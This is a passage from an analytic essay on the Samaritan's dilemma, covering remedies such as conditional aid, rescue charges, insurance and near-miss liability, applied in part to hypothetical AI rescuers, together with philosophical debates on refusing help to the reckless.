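The climber in the earlier example stops taking care because rescue costs her nothing and she knows it will come. A rescuer can try to make its help depend on what she did beforehand, or it can help everyone and charge the people it rescues. It can also act before anyone needs rescuing. Most of these remedies require the rescuer either to be willing to carry out a threat or to have good information about who took care.

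### Rules fixed in advance

Buchanan wanted Samaritans to find the strategic courage to refuse help for a while. According to *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025), he also recommended institutions that spare people any personal involvement in welfare programmes. ProMarket adds that he suggested small groups whose members influence one another, and constitutional rules that everyone accepts. According to Sescon, the usual proposal today is that the helper publicly makes its help conditional on certain behaviour, then hands the decision to an agent with instructions to enforce the conditions.

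Such rules address time inconsistency because they are meant to hold when the helper would rather give in. Aid donors tested such rules on a large scale in the 1980s, when they shifted much of their aid from roads and dams to loans that required governments to reform their policies. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, studied 220 of these reform programmes, using the judgments of the World Bank's evaluation department, which is independent of the Bank's management. More than a third had failed, yet almost all the loans were paid out in full, even when governments had not met the conditions.

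The Bank had spent more staff time supervising programmes that failed (101 weeks on average) than those that succeeded (69 weeks). This does not show that supervision did harm, because troubled programmes attract more of it. After allowing for that, Dollar and Svensson found that neither extra staff time nor extra conditions made success more likely. Domestic politics mattered more. Half of the successful programmes had democratically elected governments, for example, compared with a third of the failures.

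Donors enforced their conditions so rarely that these results cannot show what a firm rule would achieve. Conditions might still help a government that already wants to reform, by letting it make a commitment that is hard to reverse. Dollar and Svensson could not test this because they had no comparable programmes without loans.

Sympathy for the poor is only one reason donors kept paying. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, points out that a donor usually sets money aside for a particular country, so the donor's officials have nothing else to spend it on if that country fails to reform. Their superiors notice unspent budgets more readily than poor results. At Sweden's aid agency, many departments paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months, and only 2% of the staff interviewed said promotions depended on how well projects performed.

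Svensson proposed that donors pool the money for several countries and divide it according to how much each had reformed. Suppose 10 units of aid would produce 6 units of benefit in a country that has not reformed, but 9 if added to the aid of a country that has. If each country has a separate budget, the donor must choose between 6 and nothing, so it pays. Pooling the budgets lets it choose 9 instead, which makes its threat to withhold the money believable. Comparing countries also helps the donor tell bad luck from lack of effort, because a shock such as a fall in world prices would hurt them all.

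The pool stops working if every country fails to reform, because the donor then has no better use for the money and pays them all, much as a regulator rescues banks that fail together. A recipient can also recruit allies on the donor's side. *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (2004) models a government that avoids unwelcome conditions by giving a contract to a company that will then press the donor to keep paying, and offers this as one explanation of why conditions fail.

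### Handing the decision to someone else

Schmidtchen thought the only real escape from the dilemma was to give the decision to an agent. Svensson (1995), in *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?*, similarly argued that everyone might gain if donors gave the decision to an agency that cared less about poverty than they did.

In the climber example, suppose a rescue costs 80 and an agent counts each unit of the climber's loss as only 0.8. A rescue that prevents a loss of 90 is then worth only 72 to the agent, so it leaves injured climbers on the mountain. Climbers know this and take care, which reduces the total cost from 9 to 7. But the agent also abandons careful climbers who are unlucky. If it instead counted careful climbers' losses in full and careless climbers' losses at 0.8, it would rescue only the careful ones, and the total cost would fall to 6.8. The ideal agent therefore objects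 to carelessness rather than caring less about suffering in general.

*Samaritan Agents?* (Hagen 2003) showed that a donor may do better with an agent who cares more about inequality than the donor does. Suppose aid does half as much good in country A as in country B. Each country gets less aid when it earns more, so under the donor's division of the budget A keeps the benefit of only a third of its earnings and B keeps two-thirds. An agent more concerned about inequality would raise A's share to a half, so A would invest more and B less. This helps the donor because each dollar A earns saves two dollars of aid. If each country's earnings rise in proportion to the share it keeps, their combined earnings, measured by the aid needed to replace them, go up by an eighth. Hagen found that this applies to donors who are not very concerned about redistribution themselves.

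The agent may also have interests of its own. *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers* examines the harm that can result when organisations are structurally committed to transferring resources. Such an agency finds it even harder to refuse help than the taxpayers who fund it do. An agent that does refuse can keep refusing only if the people who appointed it cannot overrule it when pictures of the victims reach the news.

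### Keeping people guessing

Central banks have often stayed vague about which banks they will save, hoping that each will take care in case it is left to fail. In 1999 the economist Xavier Freixas defended this practice with a formal model. In it, a central bank should consider rescuing a failing bank only if the bank has enough uninsured debt, and should then rescue only some of the banks that qualify. But if a bank's failure would do too much damage, the best policy is to save it every time.

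A rescuer can be vague about whether it will help without knowing who took care. However, people can often work out what a benevolent rescuer will do. At a rescue cost of 80, the climber knows that the rescuer will always fly, so a statement that help "may not come" does not change her expectations. The largest banks can make a similar calculation, so only the smaller ones remain uncertain.

Real limits on the rescuer are more convincing. Suppose bad weather raises the cost of a rescue to 100, so the rescuer stays at base. If the weather is bad on 60% of days, the chance of rescue is 40%, just low enough for the climber to take care. She believes the rescuer will stay at base on those days because it has no choice. But careful climbers also go without rescue in bad weather, and any improvement in helicopters that made rescue more likely would make her careless again.

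### Charging for the rescue

If the rescuer bills the climber for the full cost of a rescue, she bears every cost of her choice. At R = 80 her expected cost is 9.0 if she is careless and 6.8 if she is careful, so she takes care. At R = 30 it is 4.0 if she is careless and 5.8 if she is careful, so she still skips her precautions, and rightly, since they would raise the total expected cost. The bill also deters people whose climb would cost more than it is worth to them.

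A threat to bill a climber for her rescue is more credible than a threat to abandon her, because the rescuer sends the bill once she is safe. Billing therefore avoids most of the time-inconsistency problem, and it directly addresses the lack of a price for rescue. The rescuer also doesn't need to know whether she was careful, because careless climbers have more accidents and so pay more often.

The bill has to exceed 52.5 to change her behaviour, and some climbers can't pay that much. The table compares the results of different ways of charging at R = 80.

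| Charge at R = 80 | Climber's cost if careless | Climber's cost if careful | Her choice | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5.2 | Careless | 9.0 |
| 80 per rescue | 9.0 | 6.8 | Careful | 6.8 |
| 40 per rescue, all she has | 5.0 | 6.0 | Careless | 9.0 |
| 80 per rescue, careless climbers only | 9.0 | 5.2 | Careful | 6.8 |
| Compulsory insurance, premium depends on care | 9.0 | 6.8 | Careful | 6.8 |
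| Compulsory insurance, flat premium of 8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | Careless | 9.0 |

A climber who has only 40 to pay a rescue bill of 80 behaves as if rescue were half price. Compulsory insurance can solve this if the insurer can see how careful she is. It charges her 8 if she is careless and 1.6 if she is careful. She can pay either premium, though she could never pay the full bill, so she has a reason to take care. If the insurer can't tell how careful she is, it charges everyone 8 and that reason disappears. The flat premium still deters people who value the climb at less than its total cost to everyone.

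New Hampshire bills hikers whose negligence led to their rescue. Hikers who bought a voluntary card beforehand are exempt unless they were reckless. Careful and careless hikers pay the same for the card, so it brings back some of the moral hazard that the bills remove.

The Mountain Rescue Association, which represents American rescue teams, opposes charging because people may put off calling for help. Suppose an injured climber faces a bill of 80. If she calls now, she pays it and suffers a remaining loss of 10, for a total of 90. If she waits, she has a 40% chance of getting down alone with a loss of 10. Otherwise she still needs the helicopter, and the delay raises her remaining loss to 50, for a total of 130. Her average loss from waiting is 82, so she waits. That is the right decision for everyone, since the helicopter may not have to fly.

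But a cold, exhausted climber can easily misjudge her chances. If she thinks they are 40% when they are 10%, waiting costs 118 on average, which is 28 more than calling at once. Waiting may also force the crew to fly at night, a danger the bill may not include. A charge she pays before the climb doesn't discourage her from calling, but it rewards care only if it depends on how well she has prepared.

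### Penalty rates and salvage awards

In *Lombard Street* (1873), the journalist Walter Bagehot similarly advised central banks to lend freely during a panic to anyone with good collateral, but at a high interest rate. The high rate discourages borrowers who could manage without help and gives banks a reason to keep their own reserves.

Banks, like climbers, may then ask for help too late. During the crisis that began in 2007, American banks avoided borrowing from the Federal Reserve because it might make them look weak, so the Fed began auctioning loans to get around their reluctance. A penalty can also make a weak bank more reckless. The bank in the earlier example, with assets of 100 and debts of 75, turned down a bad gamble. If a penalty raises its debts to 85, its owners will take the gamble, because their stake is worth 17.5 with it and only 15 with the safe assets.

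Charges also pay for rescuers, which matters when nobody has a duty to help. Under the law of salvage, someone who saves a ship or its cargo can claim a reward that depends on the value saved, the danger and the effort. William Landes and Richard Posner studied this system in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978). Letting a court set the reward helps because a captain whose ship is sinking is in no position to bargain. An injured climber would likewise agree to pay almost 90 for a rescue that costs 30. If she expected to pay that much, she would take precautions that cost more than they save, raising the total cost from 4.0 to 5.8.

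Salvage law traditionally rewarded people for saving property but not for saving lives alone. A rescuer motivated by payment might therefore go first to the ship with the most valuable cargo. The same could happen with any rescuer that depends on fees, such as a helicopter company or an AI that a firm runs for profit.

### Making near misses expensive

Liability normally makes people pay for the harm they cause, so it does little when a rescuer keeps preventing the harm. In 1983, Steven Shavell examined a version of this problem in which one party acts first and another can still avert the accident. The second should avert it if that is worth the effort, but the first may then pay nothing for creating the danger.

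Suppose a precaution costs a chemical company 2 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a dangerous fault from 5% to 1%. An explosion would do harm of 500, all borne by the company. An AI stops 19 in 20 faults from causing an explosion, and each attempt costs its operator 30. The company expects to lose 25 from each fault, so the precaution saves it only 1 a year, and it drops the precaution. Including the operator's 30, each fault costs 55, so the precaution saves 2.2 a year overall, more than it costs. If the company has to pay 30 every time the AI steps in, it keeps the precaution.

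The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a related remedy for AI disasters too large for any company to pay for. When an AI system causes a smaller injury that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. Suppose careless deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm of 1,000,000, or 100 on average, and a 10% chance of causing a small accident. If courts add 1,000 to the damages for the small accident, the developer pays the full 100 on average, and nothing needs to be collected after a catastrophe.

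Courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and they could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The small accidents must also share a cause with the catastrophe. If they don't, a developer can save money by preventing the small ones and leaving the larger danger as it was. And if a rescuer prevents every injury, there may be no lawsuit in which to award the damages, so lawmakers would need a separate charge for near misses that hurt nobody.

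### Help that arrives before the accident

A helper who expects to give in later can sometimes do better by providing insurance now instead of cash. Stephen Coate studied this in 1995. Suppose a poor family has a 10% chance of losing 50. A donor gives it 5 in cash, the price of full insurance, but the family knows the donor will cover the loss anyway and spends the money on something else. The donor spends 10 on average, the 5 in cash plus a 10% chance of paying 50. If the donor buys the insurance for the family instead, it spends only 5 and the family has the same protection.

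Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman had made a similar case in 1991 for giving help in kind, such as education. Their argument doesn't assume that poor people make bad choices, since the family in the example is right to spend the cash if it expects a second gift. The remedy depends on the donor knowing what the family needs, and it can be wasteful if the family would have insured itself. The Mongolian herders who received cash in the randomised trial were, if anything, slightly more likely to buy insurance.

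A rescuer with enough authority can require precautions that an inspector can check, such as a tent or a bank's cash reserves, instead of making threats. But a uniform rule can raise the total cost if it applies regardless of the cost of a rescue, R. Forcing the climber to take care lowers the total from 9.0 to 6.8 when R = 80, but raises it from 4.0 to 5.8 when R = 30.

### Insurers as regulators of AI companies

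An insurer has a financial reason to keep its customers careful, so some scholars want insurers to do part of a regulator's job. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge riskier ones higher premiums, refuse cover or pay for safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only when these measures prevent more harm than the cover causes by making customers less careful.

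Trout thinks this is most likely for rare disasters that hurt people who are not the company's customers. Customers can punish a firm that sells them dangerous products, but neighbours cannot. The best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects nuclear power plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

Insurance could also reduce a government's problem with bailouts. As Trout notes, a government often charges nothing for the help that people expect after a disaster. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, which persuaded them to offer more cover. But it charged them an essentially flat rate, and only after an attack, and there is evidence that insurers took less care as a result. The government had also promised to cover part of the losses from nuclear accidents,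 but it later phased out much of that promise, partly because of moral hazard, and made the industry pool more of the risk itself.

Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory for AI. A broad requirement for about $100 million of cover would achieve little, because insurers could exclude the worst disasters and the largest companies could insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. A narrower requirement would apply to a few leading developers, require at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and forbid such subsidiaries. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. They would probably not offer cover much above $500 million. Trout therefore suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or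 that the government force insurers to cover the risk jointly.

Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so the case for compulsory insurance deserves some scrutiny. Insurers have priced known dangers such as nuclear accidents fairly well, but terrorism in 2001 and business closures in the COVID-19 pandemic surprised them. They also have little data on AI disasters. Trout accepts that they might have to base premiums on crude measures such as company size, which could discourage companies from growing too fast but would not reward them for being careful. Insurers could still refuse to cover companies without particular safeguards, as many cyber insurers do when a customer lacks secure logins.

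A free rescuer would weaken insurance as a remedy too. Insurers pay for harm, so if an AI prevented most disasters at no charge, insurers' expected payments would fall and careless developers would pay low premiums. To prevent this, the rescuer would have to bill the insurer for each rescue. A $2 billion policy would also leave victims and taxpayers with 98% of the loss from a $100 billion disaster. Trout argues that raising cover above a certain level would hardly change developers' safety efforts, but nobody has measured that level.

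### Saving lives but letting stakes go

A rescuer can save people from the worst harm and leave them to bear the rest of their losses. This reduces moral hazard without requiring the rescuer to let anyone die. Regulators do this when they protect a bank's depositors but let its shareholders lose their investment, and an AI could do it by saving a factory's neighbours but not the factory.

This remedy works only if the rescuer can save a person's life without also saving their stake, which is possible with shareholders but often not with climbers. Withholding help can also expose people to worse harm than losing their stake. The Libyan coast guard saved migrants from drowning but took them back to Libya, where many returned to detention centres where United Nations investigators have documented torture.

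### Recording every rescue

A rescuer that neither refuses nor charges can still record who needed its help. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, propose keeping such a record for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as paying a deposit or booking a flat. Software can undo some of the agents' mistakes automatically, such as by cancelling a pending payment. If undoing a mistake costs almost nothing, developers may let agents guess what users want instead of checking, because users dislike being asked constantly to confirm. Developers benefit from the convenience, while other people may bear the cost of the reversals and of any mistakes that nobody can undo.

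Bhatia and Neuman therefore want every reversal to count permanently against the agent that made it necessary, even if nobody came to harm. They acknowledge that the carelessness they fear is a hypothesis that nobody has measured in working systems. A record of these reversals would help researchers measure it. It would also deal with the problem of a hidden rescuer, whose successes lead people to think a dangerous procedure is safe.

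The record changes behaviour only if someone acts on it, for example by giving unreliable agents fewer permissions. It also needs to account for the difficulty of the work, or agents with the hardest tasks will look the most careless. Bhatia and Neuman compare their proposal to aviation's records of near misses, but the American reporting system protects pilots who report them from most penalties, because fear of punishment might keep them silent. Penalties are safer with an automatic log of reversals, which doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Developers might still respond by making their agents slower to trigger a reversal, much as a climber who fears a rescue bill waits too long to call for help.

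### An AI's power to commit itself

A programmer can decide what a machine will do years before an emergency and tell everyone in advance, while a human rescuer decides when the injured climber is already in front of her. Francis and Karhu (2023) argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that this changes what a threat can achieve. They imagine police robots programmed to respond to any kidnapping with force so extreme that it would kill the kidnappers and probably the hostages. If would-be kidnappers know this, there may never be a kidnapping. A human officer facing a real kidnapping would not have the same reason to use that force, because it would be too late to deter anyone.

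An AI that would certainly leave careless climbers on the mountain could likewise bring the total cost at R = 80 down to 6.8, and might never have to leave anyone. This doesn't settle whether it would be right to build such an AI. The AI could also make mistakes. If it wrongly judged one careful climber in ten to be careless, climbers would still do best to take care, but about one careful climb in 500 would end with an accident and no rescue.

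Climbers would also need to know how the AI would behave. An inspector can read a simple rule in a program's code, but a modern language model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can yet reliably tell from its internal numbers whether it will follow such a rule. Testing the model in simulated emergencies would help, though it might behave differently in a real one. Such tests would also make it harder to keep the AI's policy deliberately vague, because people could give a copy of the AI the same emergency a thousand times and count how often it helped.

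Even a perfectly predictable AI has owners who can change it. When the first careless climber is dying on live television, they will be tempted to order a rescue, which is the temptation the AI was supposed to remove. The climber in the example takes care only if she thinks the threat not to rescue her has more than about a 47% chance of holding. If she believes the owners are 60% likely to order a rescue, she gives the threat at most a 40% chance and will be careless, however firm the AI is.

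Training an AI to be helpful could make its refusals even less believable. A human rescuer who cares more about the climber is less willing to refuse her, and so would be an AI that gave her losses a high weight. An AI that responds to arguments could also be talked out of refusing. The injured climber can say that she was unlucky, that her partner made the decisions or that she has children at home, and some of this may be true. To stick to its threat of refusal, the AI would have to ignore such appeals, although listening to them is part of what makes it useful.

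An AI that deals with millions of people has one advantage, because its choices can affect what many others expect. At R = 80, refusing one careless climber increases total losses by 10, because the rescuer avoids losing 80 but the climber loses 90. Each later climber who takes care because of the refusal reduces total losses by 2.2, so the refusal makes up for this if it convinces five people. At R = 55, it would have to convince 175. But a single publicized rescue of a careless climber could also show everyone that the threat to refuse was empty.

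AI developers' published rules for their models have so far leaned against uninvited rescue. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models absolutely forbids Claude from doing certain things, such as helping to make biological weapons, but these limits do not require Claude to prevent other people from making them. In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to take on the role of enforcing laws or morality. A company that neglected its own safety because it expected one of these models to intervene would be relying on help that neither developer had promised.

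A developer's published rules for its AI could one day set out when the AI would help, what it would charge and which precautions it expected people to take. But the rules describe how the developer wants the AI to behave, which may differ from what it does, and the developer can revise them. A contract or law that made changes slow and public would be a stronger commitment than the rules alone.

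The remedies that avoid abandoning anyone would give an AI more power. An AI that charged careful people lower premiums would need to know how people had prepared. An AI that required precautions would need the authority to close a factory or turn back a climber who had not yet harmed anyone, and it would have to overrule a government to stop an invasion. Charging for rescues would require the least power, because the AI would only have to record whom it rescued and what each rescue cost. But someone would still have to set the prices, and people who depended on the AI would have little choice but to pay them.

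## Whether a rescuer may refuse to help the reckless

A rescuer that left careless people to their fate would need less power than one that inspected everybody or overruled governments. The case for allowing it to refuse runs like this:

1. Reckless people chose the risk and knew what could happen.
2. Helping them encourages others to take similar risks.
3. The cost of the help falls on people who were careful.
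4. Nobody has a duty to help when all of this is true.

The effect of help on recklessness varies. German savings banks made riskier loans while the state guaranteed their debts, but there is no good evidence that naloxone makes drug users less careful. The burden on careful people depends on what a rescue costs. If an AI could fetch a climber off a mountain for almost nothing, the remaining reasons to refuse her would be her choice to take the risk and the example she set for others.

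### Bad luck that people chose to risk

Luck egalitarians think it unjust for people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck. Option luck is "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out" (quoted in Brouwer and Kloeg 2025, *Luck egalitarianism*), and brute luck is how all other risks turn out. In an example from Boston Review, a pedestrian has bad brute luck if a truck runs a red light and hits her on a crossing, but not if it hits her while she is jaywalking. Luck egalitarians commonly hold that society should compensate people for bad brute luck but has no duty to compensate them for bad option luck.

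If people must always bear their own option luck, meaning the results of risks they knowingly took, a rescuer may abandon many people who were not reckless. Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) criticises Eric Rakowski's version of this principle, which is the strictest. On his view, a family that builds in a flood plain has chosen the risk of floods, and a firefighter has chosen the risk of burns, so neither has a claim to public help. A careful climber who knowingly accepts a 2% chance of an accident and then falls has also had bad option luck. The case for refusal therefore has to depend on recklessness, which is more than choosing a risk.

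In *The Duty to Take Rescue Precautions*, Rulli and Wendler (2015) describe what makes a reckless choice wrong, using the example of a surfer who goes out during a tsunami warning. Others have a duty to rescue her and will probably do it, at great danger to themselves, and she could spare them that danger by giving up only a thrill. A poor man who has to cross dangerous country to reach his job need not give up the job, but if he can afford a device that helps rescuers find him, he should buy one.

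They do not conclude that the coastguard may let the surfer drown. They also think the surfer would owe less to a volunteer. They argue that if superheroes with no duty to help always caught falling parachutists, the parachutists could carry on as before without treating the superheroes unfairly, because the superheroes could stop at any time. This is doubtful, because Buchanan's Samaritan is also free to stop, yet a beneficiary who counts on her being unable to watch him suffer is still taking advantage of her.

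### The injured motorcyclist

Marc Fleurbaey's motorcyclist, Bert, is a clear case of recklessness. Albertsen and Nielsen quote the 1995 story in *What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?* (2020). Bert owns a helmet, and the law requires him to wear it, but he rides without it because he likes the wind in his hair. He ignores his mother's warning, crashes through his own carelessness and injures his head. He has no insurance and will die without an operation he cannot afford.

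A strict luck egalitarian would say that justice does not require anyone to pay for rescuing people from their own recklessness. Anderson imagines an ambulance crew leaving a driver to die by the road after learning that he caused the crash and was uninsured. She accepts that crews should rescue everyone first and settle questions of fault later. But a court might find the driver at fault while he was still on a respirator, and on the strict view he would have no claim to further treatment.

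Albertsen and Nielsen point out that people object to refusing the reckless help for different reasons, and that some find it intuitively wrong. Luck egalitarians answer with another case, in which Bert's recklessness has injured both him and a pedestrian, and the hospital can treat only one of them. Most people would choose the pedestrian. This suggests that recklessness can decide who is treated first when help is scarce, but not that a hospital may turn Bert away when a surgeon is free.

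Others object that the penalty is out of proportion to the fault. In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (2007), Fleurbaey argues that Bert chose to ride without a helmet but did not choose his head injury, and that nobody controls their luck. Bert could share the cost with everyone who took the same risk. Suppose 10,000 people ride without helmets and five of them a year need an operation costing $80,000. A yearly tax of $40 on each of the 10,000 would pay for all five operations, and riders who wore helmets would pay nothing.

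Dworkin objected that nobody would gamble if winners had to share with losers. That is true of card games played to win money, but climbers and motorcyclists take risks for other reasons, which would remain even if they had to share each other's hospital bills. Sharing works less well when the gamble is terrible on average. Albertsen and Nielsen imagine Bullet Bob, who plays Russian roulette with thin bullets that usually maim rather than kill. Even if the players shared their losses equally, Bob would be very badly off. Some luck egalitarians would help him anyway, because they also give weight to people's basic needs.

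Anderson's deeper objection is that a state cannot treat its citizens as equals and leave one of them to die when help is available. Albertsen and Nielsen consider this the only version of the objection that poses a lasting problem for luck egalitarians. It is persuasive in the case of Bert, whose operation endangers nobody. It has less force when a rescue might kill the crew, whose lives matter equally. But that danger is a reason to stay at base whether or not the climber was careless.

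Equal respect does not require society to compensate people for every loss. In another of Anderson's examples, a negligent driver injures her leg and loses her son in a crash. Society owes her treatment for the leg, but no compensation for her son's death, although his death hurts her far more.

Compulsory insurance would pay for Bert's operation without leaving the bill to careful people. The usual justification is that it protects people from their own bad choices. Anderson objects that this amounts to telling them "that they are too stupid to run their lives". In *Compulsory Insurance without Paternalism*, Bou-Habib (2006) replies that compulsory insurance does not need that justification.

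Rulli and Wendler argue that people who can afford health insurance owe it to others to buy it, because American hospitals have to give emergency care to people who cannot pay. In 2008 the unpaid cost of treating uninsured patients was about $56 billion, and public funds covered roughly three-quarters of it. The argument does not apply to people who would have to go without food or heating to pay the premium, so they would need a subsidy.

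Go (2021) observes in *Two-Level Luck Egalitarianism* that insurance also does not address one of Anderson's worries. Anderson argued that on the strict view, a post office could admit the guide dogs of people born blind and turn away those of drivers who lost their sight through their own fault. An insurance payment would not make the post office admit such a driver's dog.

### When someone else took the risk

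Bert mostly risked his own life, whereas a gambler who loses the food money endangers his child, a careless chemical firm its neighbours, and a government that provokes a war its citizens. The child's danger is bad brute luck, so most luck egalitarians would help her. Rakowski disagreed, holding that children have claims only on their parents. Neighbours and citizens may have had some say in where they live or who governs them, but rarely enough to make the danger their own gamble.

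A threat to withhold help deters a risk-taker only to the extent that he cares about the victims. Suppose a father values an evening's gambling at 10 but has an even chance of losing the food money, which would be a loss of 40 to his daughter if nobody helped. If he counts her loss in full, his expected loss under the threat is 20, so he stays at home. If he counts her loss at two-fifths, his expected loss is only 8, so he gambles, and half the time she goes hungry. The threat fails with the parents who care least, whose children are most likely to need help.

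Other people can also exploit the rescuer's concern for the victims. A ruler who is sure that relief agencies will come may neglect to store grain, and a more ruthless one could block the relief and demand payment for letting it in. The more the agencies care about his people, the more he can demand, just as smugglers could save on fuel because rescuers cared about the passengers.

A rescuer can reduce this problem by helping only the victims, for instance by feeding the child but leaving the father's debts unpaid. This usually still helps the father, since he has more money to gamble with when his daughter eats at school. If a ruler controls the only road to the hungry and demands payment to open it, the rescuer cannot help them without rewarding him. Paying may encourage other rulers to make the same demand, but refusing may kill people who had no part in his decision. This is the hardest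 case for anyone who thinks a rescuer must always help.

### Threatening something that would be wrong to do

If a rescuer may leave careless people in danger, it may presumably warn them that it will. A puzzle arises if leaving them would be wrong but sincerely threatening to leave them would make everyone careful. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, studied the same puzzle about nuclear weapons. In Kavka's case, a nation believes that only a real intention to retaliate will prevent a nuclear attack, but it also knows that retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people.

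Most moralists have assumed that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thought an intention meant to deter could be an exception, because the intention itself affects what others do, and if it succeeds, nobody performs the act. He drew three uncomfortable conclusions:

- It can be right to form an intention to do something wrong.
- A rational and good person cannot form that intention, because she sees conclusive reasons against the act.
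- She may therefore be right to try to corrupt herself, for example through a course of re-education, until she would be willing to do it.

This makes Buchanan's strategic courage look less admirable. If it is wrong to leave an injured climber on the mountain, a rescuer who hardens herself until she could do it has corrupted herself in Kavka's sense, however good her reasons are.

Philosophers have disputed each step. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, rejects the argument that nuclear deterrence is wrong because of the intention behind it, though he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence. David Gauthier holds that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. By that reasoning, a rescuer whose policy of refusing help is a good one should follow it even when the climber is dying in front of her. David Lewis, in *Devil's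 Bargains*, sides with Kavka against Gauthier but warns that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical.

Kavka's argument applies only when a threat is probably necessary and very likely to prevent an enormous injustice, one at least roughly as harmful as the threatened act. A threat to leave a climber behind does not qualify, because she endangers mainly herself and a bill or an equipment check might be enough to make her careful. An AI's threat not to stop a war would come closer, because millions of lives could be at stake. But civilians would suffer if the AI carried out the threat, and like the gambler, leaders who cared little about them might ignore it.

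A rescuer could bluff instead, announcing that it will abandon careless climbers while secretly planning to save them. It would then be lying rather than intending a wrong, but the bluff may not last. Suppose that in 1,000 climbs, 50 climbers ignore the threat and about five of them have an accident. The first rescue may expose the bluff.

The rescuer could also commit itself to refusing by handing the decision to a machine or to an agent keen to punish carelessness. With a rescue cost of 80, this lowers the total cost of the 1,000 climbs from 9,000 to 6,960, but about five injured people are left on the mountain. Whoever set up the arrangement knew this would happen and is still responsible for it. Kavka wanted his argument to hold even for people who think some acts are always wrong, so he limited it to threats with only a small risk of leading to such an act. A single nuclear threat might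 meet that condition, but a rescuer that threatened to refuse help to thousands of climbers if they were reckless would almost certainly have to carry out the threat, as would an AI that made a similar threat to millions of people.

Finally, the rescuer could decline to make the threat. Kavka suspected that someone who lets a disaster happen rather than corrupt himself may care too much about his own purity. That suspicion is fair only if nothing else would have prevented the disaster, and most rescuers can instead charge people or require them to take care.

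### Refusing, charging and requiring care

The table shows where the main objections apply to each policy.

| Objection | Refusing help | Charging afterwards | Requiring care beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| It abandons people in danger | Yes | No | No, if rule-breakers still get help |
| Careful people pay for careless ones | No | Only if the careless cannot pay | Only for accidents that still happen |
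| The penalty exceeds the fault | Often | If the bill is ruinous | Rarely |
| It hurts people who did not take the risk | Yes, if they share the danger | If they depend on the person who pays | Rarely |
| It overrides people's choices | No | No | Yes |

A rescuer who charges the reckless must still decide how much they should pay. Albertsen and Nielsen discuss Serena Olsaretti's argument that holding someone responsible for a choice does not settle which costs he should bear. An employer could hold a late worker responsible by docking his pay, making him work extra minutes or dismissing him. Similarly, Bert might owe the full $80,000 for his operation or only the $40 tax that reflects the risk he took. The smaller charge addresses the complaint about proportion and is less likely to impoverish any children he has.

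A charge must also take into account why someone took the risk. Brouwer and Kloeg give the example of Agnes, who is hurt while saving a neighbour from a burning house. She chose the danger as deliberately as Bert did, but few people would want to bill her.

Requiring precautions restricts people who would rather accept the risk, and some of them might offer to waive any right to rescue. Rulli and Wendler think such a waiver would not release the rescuers, because the duty to rescue comes partly from compassion and not only from the victim's rights. They distinguish the waiver from a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion. The Witness does not want the treatment, whereas most stranded hikers want to be rescued. A rescuer that cannot in good conscience leave them stranded has a reason to insist on precautions, to protect its crews and the people who pay for them.

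The burden that careless people put on others becomes a weaker reason to require precautions as rescue gets easier and safer. If an AI could save a climber with almost no effort or risk to anyone, her carelessness would burden nobody else, and making her take care would be paternalism. The AI would have a better reason to require precautions from a chemical company or a government, whose carelessness endangers other people.
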